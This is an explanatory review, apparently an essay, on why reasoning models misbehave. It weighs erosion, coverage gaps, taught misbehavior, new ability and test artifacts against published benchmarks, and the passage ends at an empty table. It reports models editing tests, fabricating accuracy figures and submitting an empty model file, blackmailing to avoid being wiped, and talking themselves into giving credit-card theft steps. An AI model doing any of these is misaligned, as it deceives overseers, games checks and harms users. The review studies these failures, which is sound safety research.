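# Why reasoning models misbehave: separating the effect of capability training from rival explanations

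## What are reasoning models, and what misbehavior needs explaining?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. The chain of thought is ordinary text in which the model can try an idea, find a fault in it and try another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares how models with and without reasoning answer a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. The model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then defended it line by line. The reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and preferred the coffee beans.

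Reasoning models have also complied with harmful requests, cheated on tasks and, in staged tests, resisted shutdown and blackmailed people. Developers build these models with heavy reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones) on subjects such as mathematics and code. That training is the obvious explanation for the misbehavior and may well cause some of it, but several other explanations fit many of the same observations. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how these models are made.

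### From raw text to a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict what comes next. The result is a base model. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released the data and the saved copies of the model, or checkpoints, from every stage. Its base model learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It then learned from another 100 billion in a "midtraining" phase that focused more on mathematics, code and question answering, and that deliberately included some instructions and chains of thought. For the larger version of Olmo 3, pretraining and midtraining took about 47 days on a large cluster, and the later stages took about nine.

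A base model continues text and has no fixed character, but it has learned a great deal about how people behave and how AIs behave in fiction and commentary. A model's pretraining prior is the set of expectations about AI behavior that it learned from its pretraining text.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million chains of thought from two existing reasoning models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Learning to imitate those models' mathematics from so many examples may also teach the new model some of their other behaviors.

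The next stage is training on preferences. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Olmo 3 was instead trained directly on about 200,000 pairs of better and worse responses, with no separate reward model.

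Safety training is any training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or behave honestly and within limits. It can use any of the techniques above, so it's better thought of as a purpose than a stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety reward model for the reasoning model of the same name, built from 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". OpenAI's safety overview for its much newer GPT-6 Astra describes alignment work that runs from choosing pretraining data to grading outputs during reinforcement learning.

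Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the training stage that most distinguishes reasoning models. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right. It is the main form of what OpenAI and others call capability-focused reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks such as mathematics, coding or tool use and includes no reward for safe behavior.

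The order of the stages varies between developers. Olmo 3's reasoning model went through RLVR last. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1 with two rounds of reinforcement learning and added rewards for general queries, including safety, only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps. They kept that part short because they found that longer training against a learned preference model could lead to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) describe a portion of o3's capability-focused reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. Any misbehavior that arose in that portion can't have come from safety training wearing off, because o3 hadn't had any safety training yet.

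### One step of RLVR

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

With Guo and colleagues' settings, the model writes 16 separate attempts, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A simple program finds the final answer in each attempt, usually inside a box that the instructions asked for, and compares it with 47. Suppose four attempts end in 47 and get a reward of 1, while the other twelve end in something else (53 would be a common mistake, from forgetting the overlap) and get 0. DeepSeek's rule also rewards the right format, but if all 16 attempts have it, the format reward cancels out.

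The algorithm then grades each attempt against its own group. For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$, the score, or "advantage", is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update changes the network's weights to make the text of the four correct attempts somewhat more likely and the text of the other twelve somewhat less likely. If all 16 had passed, or all 16 had failed, no attempt would differ from the group's mean, so the problem would not push the model toward better answers.

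Two mechanisms limit how much the model changes during training. One caps how much a single update can gain by making a given output more or less likely. The other penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. In DeepSeek's runs, however, the latest model replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but did little to keep the model close to its starting point.

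In practice, each training step covers 32 problems, and training takes thousands of steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related experimental model that skipped supervised fine-tuning, was trained for 10,400 steps. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began checking its own work and trying alternatives, though nobody had shown it how.

The checker in this example looked only at each attempt's final number. Suppose one of the four successful attempts counted 34 multiples of 3 and then subtracted 7 for the overlap. Both figures are wrong, but the errors cancel and the attempt arrives at 47. It gets the same +1.7 as the others, so the update makes its bad arithmetic more likely along with the rest of the attempt. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize the whole approach because a right answer can come from flawed logic or lucky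 errors. They add that models trained this way often judge faulty proofs to be valid.

The problem is more worrying in programming tasks, where the checker typically runs tests on the model's code. If the model can alter the tests, passing them no longer shows that the code works. The reward also has no term for honesty about how the model got its result, or for harm to someone outside the task. Usually this makes no difference, because a task like counting multiples of 3 gives the model no opportunity for misconduct. The omission rewards misconduct only when misconduct can raise the score and the model finds a way to do it.

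Even a checker without loopholes can leave a model with the wrong goal, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralization. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* uses the standard example of a video-game agent whose training levels always had the coin on the right. "Get the coin" and "move right" earned exactly the same reward in training. The agent learned to move right, so it missed the coin when the coin was somewhere else.

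### Three families of misbehavior

People often discuss the misbehavior of reasoning models as one phenomenon. There are at least three, and they look quite different up close.

The most familiar misbehavior is complying with harmful requests in chat. For instance, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) can lead DeepSeek-R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable.

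Reasoning models have also cheated on tasks. ICLR Blogposts describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited a test file so that every test would pass, and how o3 traced its way into the scoring system and retrieved answers the system had already calculated.

The third family is harmful action by agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps. It includes blackmail, sabotage and resistance to shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) quotes from a fictional scenario in which the model has the goal of serving American interests and can read and send a company's email. It learns that Kyle, an employee, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that choose blackmail often reason that they can't serve American interests once they are wiped, and that the affair gives them leverage.

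One reason to think these have different causes is that the bad idea comes from a different place in each. In the chat case it comes from the user, and the model fails to do what ordinary safety training teaches, which is to refuse. In the cheating case the user wants working code and would be annoyed to learn what happened, but cheating raises the score. A model could be excellent at refusing to help with explosives and still edit the tests. In the blackmail case nobody asks for harm, and it's hard to see what mathematics problem would have rewarded blackmail. The model comes up with the idea itself, in a kind of situation that its safety training may never have included.

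So applying a finding about one family to another requires an argument. The families do overlap somewhat. Someone who asks a coding agent to carry out a cyberattack is a harmful user, as in the chat cases, but the agent has tools and can do the damage itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers that situation under agentic safety, and has separate chapters for harmful requests in conversation and for the alignment assessment, which deals with what the model does on its own initiative.

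### Five explanations

Five explanations for all this are in play.

- Erosion: later capability training weakened safety behavior that the model already had. If so, a checkpoint from before the capability training should behave better than the finished model in the same situation.
- Coverage gap: safety training never included the kind of setting in which the model misbehaved. A model that has practiced good conduct only in chat may fall back on its pretraining prior once it has an email account and a goal.
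- Taught misbehavior: capability training itself rewarded bad conduct, or a motive that leads to it. A model that earned reward by editing tests may keep editing tests, or it may have learned something broader, such as doing whatever it believes a grader rewards.
- New ability: the disposition was there all along, and the model has only now become able to act on it. Its propensity, meaning how often it tries to do something when it is able to, need not have changed at all.
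- Test artifact: the prompt, the scenario, the grader or the sampling settings produced the measured misbehavior. A story that closes off every exit except blackmail, or a grader that mistakes a blunt email for a threat, can yield an alarming rate that tells us little about ordinary use.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A blackmail rate might be high because safety training included no agent tasks, because the model has become good enough to connect information from two emails, and because whoever wrote the scenario made the affair hard to miss. Different explanations may also be right for different families. For example, erosion might account for some lost refusals in chat, while taught misbehavior accounts for the edited tests. But erosion and a coverage gap conflict somewhat, at least for the same behavior in the same setting, because later training can't erode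 good agent behavior that the model never learned.

The list also isn't quite exhaustive. Kutasov and colleagues considered another possible explanation for Claude 4's blackmail, that training meant to make the model helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged this behavior.

What a developer should do depends on which explanation is right. If capability training erodes safety, safety training should come later or continue throughout. If safety training has a coverage gap, developers need new kinds of safety data but can leave capability training alone. If capability training teaches misbehavior, they need to fix its graders and tasks. Kutasov and colleagues, whose methods target blackmail, say they don't expect those methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack where its training encourages it. They also warn that training directly on a blackmail test is likely to fix the symptom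 and leave the underlying problem in place. Forecasts about stronger models also depend on the cause, as does the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, which means roughly that skill carries over to new situations more readily than good behavior does. If capability training erodes safety or teaches misbehavior, more of the same training should make matters worse, and Kutasov and colleagues report that the mix of tasks in such training is growing quickly. If the cause is a coverage gap, trouble should appear whenever models enter a setting that safety training hasn't reached, then shrink as the training catches up. If models misbehave because they have become more able to act on bad dispositions, stronger models will do so more often even with flawless graders, and a weaker model's clean record is poor evidence of good dispositions. If the test itself produces the measured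 rate of misbehavior, that rate can't support a forecast in either direction until someone builds a better test.

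## What comparison would show that capability training was the cause?

In the cleanest experiment, a developer would train two copies of the same model, one with capability-focused reinforcement learning and the other with a similar amount of unrelated training, then test both for misbehavior in the same way. If only the first copy's behavior got worse, capability training would almost certainly be the cause. Hardly anyone outside the big developers can run this experiment on a large model, so most published evidence comes from comparisons with confounds, meaning other differences that could produce the same result.

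### Six comparisons, from loosest to tightest

When we compare models from different makers, or generations from one maker, only the test stays the same. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a weakness in command-line tasks and counts how often agents exploit it. Google's Gemini does so far more often than the other models. The cause may be Google's reinforcement learning, but it may also be its safety training, its pretraining data or the software that connects the model to its tools, since each agent ran in its own software.

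Sibling models share a base model, so pretraining can't explain a difference between them, but anything after pretraining still can. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, sent harmful requests to twelve versions of the smaller Olmo 3. On the SORRY-Bench requests, the final reasoning model ("Think") gave unsafe answers 7.6% of the time and its non-reasoning sibling ("Instruct") 3.9%. The gap may not come from reasoning training, because, as Latif and colleagues warn, the two branches differ in both data and objectives. The branches also overlap, since *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model. The "non-reasoning" sibling had therefore already imitated a huge number of chains of thought, and further fine-tuning then took its unsafe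 rate from 8.9% to 3.0%.

The same experiment shows why siblings need a third member, the base model. Ettinger and colleagues also trained versions of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, and the mathematics version gave unsafe answers 35.1% of the time. Next to Instruct's 3.9%, that looks as though mathematics training multiplied unsafe answers by nine. But the base model's rate was 39.0%. The large gap exists because Instruct's training made the model much safer and the mathematics training mostly left it alone. (On a second set of requests, AILuminate, the mathematics version was slightly worse than the base model, at 39.2% against 35.4%.)

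Testing the same model before and after training holds the starting point constant. But training changes ability and disposition together, and further training of almost any kind can disturb earlier behavior. A comparison arm with different training helps with the latter problem. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) includes such an arm and reports that RLVR left harmfulness about the same, while supervised fine-tuning raised it.

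Testing checkpoints from a single training run shows when a behavior appears, as in OpenAI's work on o3. If the behavior first appears halfway through reinforcement learning, earlier stages can't be the whole explanation. But the model also becomes more capable during the run, so misbehavior could increase either because training taught the model to misbehave or because the model became able to.

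For taught misbehavior, the best design repeats the same training run with the exploitable flaw removed. A developer might train a model on coding tasks with test files it can edit, then train another copy on the same tasks with those files locked. If only the first model misbehaves elsewhere, the opportunity to cheat made the difference. One confound remains, because the model that can't cheat has to learn to solve the problems and so ends up with somewhat different skills. The comparison also reveals almost nothing about erosion, since any erosion common to both runs cancels out.

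Finally, some models let the user switch thinking off. Comparing the same model with thinking on and off holds the most fixed, because the weights are identical, and it's the right way to find out whether writing a chain of thought changes the answer. But it's a poor test of what capability training did, because that training shaped the weights used in both modes.

The switch also doesn't turn thinking off completely. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on competition mathematics. The model wrote an average of 11,394 tokens and got 63% right with thinking on, compared with 4,062 tokens and 24% with thinking off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the "off" mode of such models as a softened form of thinking.

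Results from switching thinking on and off also conflict. Latif and colleagues found that thinking raised Qwen3's unsafe rate at all four sizes they tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the increase for the largest model was not quite statistically significant. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), which used 2,000 harmful queries, also reports an increase at every size, with the biggest in the largest model. But in *SafeRBench* (2025), thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier and the mid-sized ones safer. These studies used different prompts and graders, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

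### DeepSeek-V3 against R1-Zero

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the most striking sibling comparison for cheating. It tested 13 models on multi-step office-style computing tasks. Each model could run shell commands and Python, and read and write files. The instructions were to complete the task, and they didn't mention monitoring or cheating. Every task had an honest solution, and most also had a shortcut, such as a file of precomputed answers next to the logs that the model was supposed to search.

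In one task, the agent had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that it never loaded the model. R1-Zero then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. In its chain of thought, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission under time pressure. The submission passed the visible checks, but Thaman's software caught it by recomputing the results on hidden data.

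DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and a base model. Their exploit rates were far apart:

| Task family | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipelines | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Searching logs | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Speeding up programs | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Rebuilding data from many files | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Overall | 0.6% | 13.9% |

The 95% confidence intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall gap. The agreement among the four families, which Thaman treats as extra evidence, probably adds little. The intervals imply roughly 275 trials per model, and so about two exploits by V3 in total. Two exploits can't produce a nonzero rate in all four families, so V3's family figures can't be simple counts from that many trials.

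V3 and R1-Zero differ in their whole post-training pipeline (everything after pretraining), so Thaman calls the comparison observational and says it doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. If anything, the caveat should be stronger. Thaman labels V3 as focused on supervised fine-tuning, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes reinforcement learning for V3 too, using the same algorithm as R1-Zero and rule-based rewards for some mathematics and coding problems. V3 also learned from reasoning data generated by an internal version of R1. So V3 had some of the kind of training suspected of causing the misbehavior, along with a lot of other training that R1-Zero never got.

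Some of that other training taught V3 to follow instructions. V3 scores 86.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, while *DeepSeek-R1* reports a score of 46.6% for R1-Zero. Thaman counts skipping a required step as an exploit, and R1-Zero's most common exploits were of that general kind. A model that routinely ignores instructions may skip steps without pursuing a higher score, but it's harder to explain invented accuracy figures that way.

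The bigger gap in the evidence is that Thaman didn't test the base model, so these numbers can't show whether reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's rate or V3's broader training lowered V3's. The Olmo 3 results show that the second possibility is plausible, at least for harmful requests in chat. Testing the base model would be difficult, since a model that merely continues text may not be able to use the tools at all. But even a rough figure would be more useful than testing another pair of related finished models. Adding the finished DeepSeek-R1, which did get safety rewards, would be easier.

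Erosion of earlier safety training, at least, can be ruled out, because R1-Zero went straight from the base model into reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. However, DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages in its pretraining data, so the base model may have picked up some of a trained assistant's behavior from them. That influence seems much too weak to account for a gap of 13 percentage points.

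The other four explanations remain possible. Taught misbehavior is consistent with the result, although R1-Zero trained on self-contained problems rather than long tasks with tools, so it presumably learned a general habit of satisfying checkers rather than these particular tricks. A coverage gap is also consistent, in an extreme form, because R1-Zero had no safety training. New ability might contribute, since R1-Zero completed slightly more tasks than V3 (81.2% against 77.8%). The test itself also matters a good deal. When Thaman removed stray files, protected the graders and added checks between steps, the average exploit rate across models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of task success. This resembles the flaw-removal design but happens at test time, so it shows how much opportunity matters but not where the disposition to exploit it came from.

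Making the tasks harder to solve honestly, while leaving the same shortcuts available, narrowed the relative gap between V3 and R1-Zero. V3's cheating rate rose to 3.9%, still well below R1-Zero's, which rose to 22.3%.

Thaman finds a difference in the same direction at other companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, exploited 0.9% of the time. The rates for OpenAI's reasoning models were 6.8% for o1, 7.1% for o3-mini, 8.4% for o4-mini and 11.8% for o3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash exploited 0.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.6%. These comparisons are looser than the DeepSeek pair because OpenAI's models span several generations and Google's differ in size as well as training.

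Results from Anthropic's models make it harder to believe that capability training simply raises the rate of misbehavior. Thaman compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and treats 3.7 as the one that relies more on reasoning. But in order of release, the rates are 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Whatever raised the rate in 3.7, Anthropic brought it back down in a model that was better at the tasks.

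### Why the order of training matters

Erosion needs safety training to have come first, so the published order of training can rule it out for some models.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the largest Qwen3 models. The model first learns to imitate long chains of thought, then goes through reinforcement learning on 3,995 checkable problems. It is then fine-tuned to add the non-thinking mode, and finally goes through a general round of reinforcement learning that includes alignment with human preferences. Because preference training comes last, the reasoning stage can't have eroded it. Erosion could happen only during the last stage, which rewards tool use alongside preferences.

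The smaller Qwen3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, did not go through most of this training. Alibaba instead trained them to match the outputs of the larger models. All four models in Latif and colleagues' thinking-on-and-off test were in this smaller group, so the test could not have directly shown how reinforcement learning affected them, even if the switch had worked perfectly.

Like the large Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-R1 received its explicit safety rewards at the very end of training, so there was little later training to erode its safety behavior. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a family of NVIDIA models trained in the opposite order, with reinforcement learning from human feedback first and mathematics and code afterwards. Human feedback comes first partly because it shortens the model's thinking and makes later training more stable. The later stages could have eroded safety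 behavior in these models, but training on human preferences is broader than safety training and may have instilled less safety behavior to begin with.

Olmo 3 Think is the best model to examine, because its safety training came before the final reinforcement learning stage and its data are public. Ettinger and colleagues included about 90,000 safety prompts in the smaller model's supervised fine-tuning and about 12,000 in its preference training. The final stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. If reasoning training reliably weakened refusals, the model's safety score should have fallen. Instead it rose from 65.8 after fine-tuning to 67.7 after preference training and 70.7 at the end. Latif and colleagues found a small change in the other direction, with unsafe answers on AILuminate rising from 13.8% after fine-tuning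 to 15.3% in the final model.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the simplest version of each explanation, taken alone. "Before" and "after" refer to capability training.

| Explanation | Chat refusals, before and after | Agent behavior, before and after | Base model | Clearer instructions | Adding agentic safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Good before, worse after | Worse after, if safety training had covered agents | Poor; safety training had improved on it | Help somewhat, if the model still knows the rule | Helps, but later capability training wears it away again |
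| Coverage gap | Good before and after | Poor before and after | Resembles the finished model's agent behavior | Help if they make the case resemble the safety training | Large, lasting improvement |
| Taught misbehavior | Little change, unless the model learned a broad bad motive | Worse after, especially where cheating earned reward | Misbehaves less than the finished model | Help if the model misread the task; help less if it is reward-seeking | Partial improvement; flawed rewards can undo it |
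| New ability | Little change in refusals; harmful answers become more useful | More misbehavior after, but equal propensity on tasks both versions can do | Same disposition, with failed or clumsy attempts | Help about equally before and after | Helps if it changes the disposition |
| Test artifact | Change with the prompt, grader or sampling settings | Changes with the scenario or grader | Also scores badly, if the test can run on it | Large improvement where the original task was ambiguous | Better scores on similar tests, perhaps little change elsewhere |

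The two before-and-after columns are the most informative, and researchers need both. Suppose a model refuses harmful chat requests equally well before and after capability training but behaves much worse as an agent afterwards. General erosion then looks unlikely, and so does a pure coverage gap, which would have caused poor agent behavior from the start. The main candidates would be taught misbehavior and new ability. Researchers can separate these by testing both checkpoints on temptations easy enough for the weaker one to act on.

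Erosion and taught misbehavior can look identical in the agent column, but the base model's results help distinguish them. If the base model cheated a lot, safety training stopped the cheating, and capability training brought it back, then capability training eroded the safety training. If neither the base model nor the safety-trained model cheated much, capability training probably taught the agent to cheat.

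Researchers can test the effect of clearer instructions without an earlier checkpoint, so this is the easiest comparison to run. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, telling agents not to hack reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Giving them more information about the planted weakness reduced it further for most models, though Gemini's rate stayed high even under the most explicit instructions. So ambiguity about what the user wanted explains some, but not all, of the cheating on those tasks. A model that pursues reward regardless of instructions would still cheat when they are clear, but so would one that is bad at following instructions, as R1-Zero may be, judging by its IFEval score.

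## Does reasoning training wear away earlier safety training?

The best place to look for erosion of safety training is a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and then gets reasoning training with no safety data. Many such models exist, because fine-tuning a released chat model on worked solutions to hard problems is cheap. One of them, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 examples from STEM problems and puzzles.

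Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, put 1,000 harmful questions to the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 and to the chat model it came from, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The chat model gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for s1.1. Some of the questions are mild, such as one that asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* compares the same two models using a different grader and also reports a rise, from 9.9% to 50.3%.

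Huang and colleagues also tested two other reasoning models that they trace to the same chat model. LIMO gave harmful answers 29.5% of the time and a DeepSeek model 50.7%. They point out that the models with better reasoning scores were also more harmful. But three models are too few to establish a trend, especially when each was trained on different data.

The rise also shows up in other model families. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested nine reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. The reasoning models complied 60% to 95% of the time without the user trying to trick them, compared with less than 5% for the corresponding models without reasoning training.

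Not all nine models are evidence of erosion. Two are "distilled" models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 outputs of DeepSeek-R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) lists those smaller models as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, neither of which is a chat model. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as released, gave harmful answers to 62.6% of one large set of requests. A model fine-tuned from it therefore has little safety behavior to lose. The s1.1 models are much better evidence, because they started from chat models that refused harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter version complied with 80.2% of the StrongREJECT requests.

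### From recognizing harm to helping anyway

When a user asked s1.1 for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, the model wrote in its chain of thought that this was a problem. It then wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, though the user had mentioned nothing like this, and described how to steal the details. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies the sort of excuse that a human attacker would normally have to write. Other common excuses were that the request was hypothetical, educational or for a story. Phrases like these don't appear in s1.1's training data, so the model can't simply have copied them.

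To see what changes inside the model, Yong and Bach looked for two directions in its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). The first is a rough scale for compliance. They found it by instructing the original chat model either to help with everything or to refuse everything, and taking the average difference in activations. The second is a scale for perceived harmfulness, which they found in a similar way, using instructions to label requests safe or unsafe.

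The process then seems to go like this:

1. Reasoning training makes the model more compliant in general. When it finishes reading a harmful request, before it has written a word, the original chat model sits far toward the refusing end of the compliance scale and s1.1 sits far toward the helping end.
2. The model starts its chain of thought and often remarks that the request is harmful or illegal.
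3. It writes an excuse. On average, a sentence of this kind moves compliance up by 3.1 points and perceived harmfulness down by 2.9.
4. It answers as though the request were less harmful.

Yong and Bach tested the third step by stopping the model when it wrote an excuse and regenerating that sentence until it contained none. The replacement sentences moved both scales by 0.2 or less, so the excuse itself seems to cause the shift. When they artificially raised perceived harmfulness back up after the excuse, the model refused more often.

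Self-jailbreaking can't be the full explanation, since it accounts for only about 20% to 60% of the successful harmful requests, depending on the model. In the rest, the model complied and the grader found no excuse. The general increase in compliance may therefore matter more than the excuses.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, describe a different point of failure. They trained a small classifier, or probe, to estimate from a model's activations at any point in the text how likely the model is to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, this refusal score rises as the model thinks about a harmful request, then plateaus at about the level seen in safer models. It drops sharply at the last few tokens of the reasoning, where the model writes the fixed marker that ends its thinking.

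That marker is the same in every response, so the drop must come from information the model carries over from earlier text. Attention heads are the components that move this information from one position to another. Yin and colleagues measured how each head affected the refusal score and found that a small number lowered it. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Qwen3-Thinking and Microsoft's Phi reasoning model, which were safer to begin with, showed little or no drop in the refusal score.

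The probe could score well by detecting harmful topics rather than refusal, because its refusal examples all came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations. In that case, the high plateau would show that the model still recognized harm, not that it was about to refuse.

Results from Yamaguchi and colleagues make that reading more likely. They took prompts that DeepSeek's distilled Llama model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, and regenerated its reasoning from different points. Often the first sentence settled the outcome. For a request about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 continuations when the opening described someone else asking the question, but complied almost every time when the opening had the model itself trying to figure out how to do it. If the first sentence mostly fixes the outcome, a refusal score that stays high until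 the last few tokens probably isn't measuring an intention to refuse. However, they chose these prompts because the outcome varied so much, and other prompts may work differently.

The same opening sentences had similar effects on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, which had a different starting point but the same teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited the association from DeepSeek-R1, which would make it a side effect of imitation. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with reinforcement learning and had explicit safety training, settled on a response more gradually.

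A third account is that refusal and mathematics use some of the same neurons, so training that adjusts those neurons for mathematics could disturb refusal. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified neurons that are more active when a model refuses a request than when it gets a similar request and doesn't refuse. Setting these neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3 percentage points and cut accuracy in mathematics by 18.2 points. Setting random neurons to zero lowered the rate of harmful answers by 2.2 points and cut accuracy in mathematics by 7.3. These results suggest that refusal and mathematics share neurons, but those neurons might just be important for nearly everything. A similar drop in, say, translation would suggest that the link to mathematics isn't special.

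Yan and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the training increases harmful answers. They fine-tuned eight models on school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and harmful answers rose by about 5 points on average. When they kept the problems but changed the task to copying out part of the text, the rate changed by only −0.05 points, compared with +5.27 with reasoning. This suggests that exposure to mathematics alone isn't the cause, but the control is weaker than it looks because a chat model can already copy text and may hardly have to change to do so.

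In their other, more informative comparison, they had a language model rewrite the worked solutions to include lazy habits, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess or following only part of the instructions. Training on these raised the rate of harmful answers in all eight models, by about 15 points on average. Training on solutions of similar length with the habits edited out raised the rate by about 2 points on average and lowered it in five of the eight models. The habits in the training text seem to matter more than whether it contains reasoning.

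### Is the safety knowledge lost or overridden?

Yong and Bach argue that the earlier safety training is overridden. When they asked the reasoning models to label the same harmful requests safe or unsafe, the models got 95% to 99% right. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every request was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. They also report that the model correctly described the request as harmful in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases. But their grader's instructions defined self-jailbreaking as rationalizing a request that the model clearly understands to be harmful, so a high figure was almost guaranteed.

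The interventions are more convincing evidence. Increasing perceived harmfulness, switching off a few attention heads, and cutting the reasoning short all made models refuse more. None of these interventions teaches a model anything, so the models must still have had what they needed to recognize and refuse these requests.

Results from adding a small amount of safety data support the same conclusion. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original chat model with 50 safety examples mixed into the 1,000 reasoning examples. The new model complied with 4.9% of the StrongREJECT requests instead of 80.2%, and it reasoned as well as before. Because the safety examples were added during reasoning training, they prevented the loss of safety rather than repaired it. The protection was weaker against prompts designed to trick the model, where compliance fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. About 37% of the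 new model's safe responses still contained an excuse for helping, but the model refused anyway, which again suggests that general compliance is the main problem.

Restoring safety to a finished reasoning model can weaken its reasoning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the original chat model's 40.8%. Safety examples with long chains of thought reduced accuracy much less, to 56.3%, but left harmful answers at 30.8%. This trade-off is the "safety tax" in the paper's title.

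The safety tax looks like the same erosion in reverse, with safety training weakening reasoning. Fine-tuning a model repeatedly on one narrow kind of example weakens abilities that the examples don't use, whether the examples are mathematics or refusals. A reasoning model is especially likely to stop reasoning if it is trained to produce one short, fixed thought. So the size of the tax probably depends more on the training method than on any deep conflict between reasoning and safety. Yin and colleagues achieved a better tradeoff by choosing the 700 examples on which the refusal score fell furthest. In DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, this cut harmful answers on one benchmark from 32% to 5% and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test by one point.

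For s1.1, then, the evidence favors overriding. After the training, the model could still tell that a request was harmful, but that judgment had less effect on its response. For a user, this is still erosion, because the model used to refuse and now doesn't. Overriding also helps explain why so few examples can prevent this erosion.

### Is reinforcement learning to blame?

Nearly every model discussed so far learned to reason by imitation, including s1.1, LIMO, DeepSeek's distilled models and all the models that Yan and colleagues fine-tuned. There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning has the same effect.

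*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* directly compares supervised fine-tuning with RLVR, using five sets of harmful prompts and a harmfulness score from 0 to 4. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score by an average of 0.828. RLVR changed it by −0.019, which is indistinguishable from zero.

That average combines very different starting points. The table shows the share of harmful answers on I-BeaverTails, which has 1,000 prompts and is by far the largest of the five sets.

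| Finished model | Training | Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
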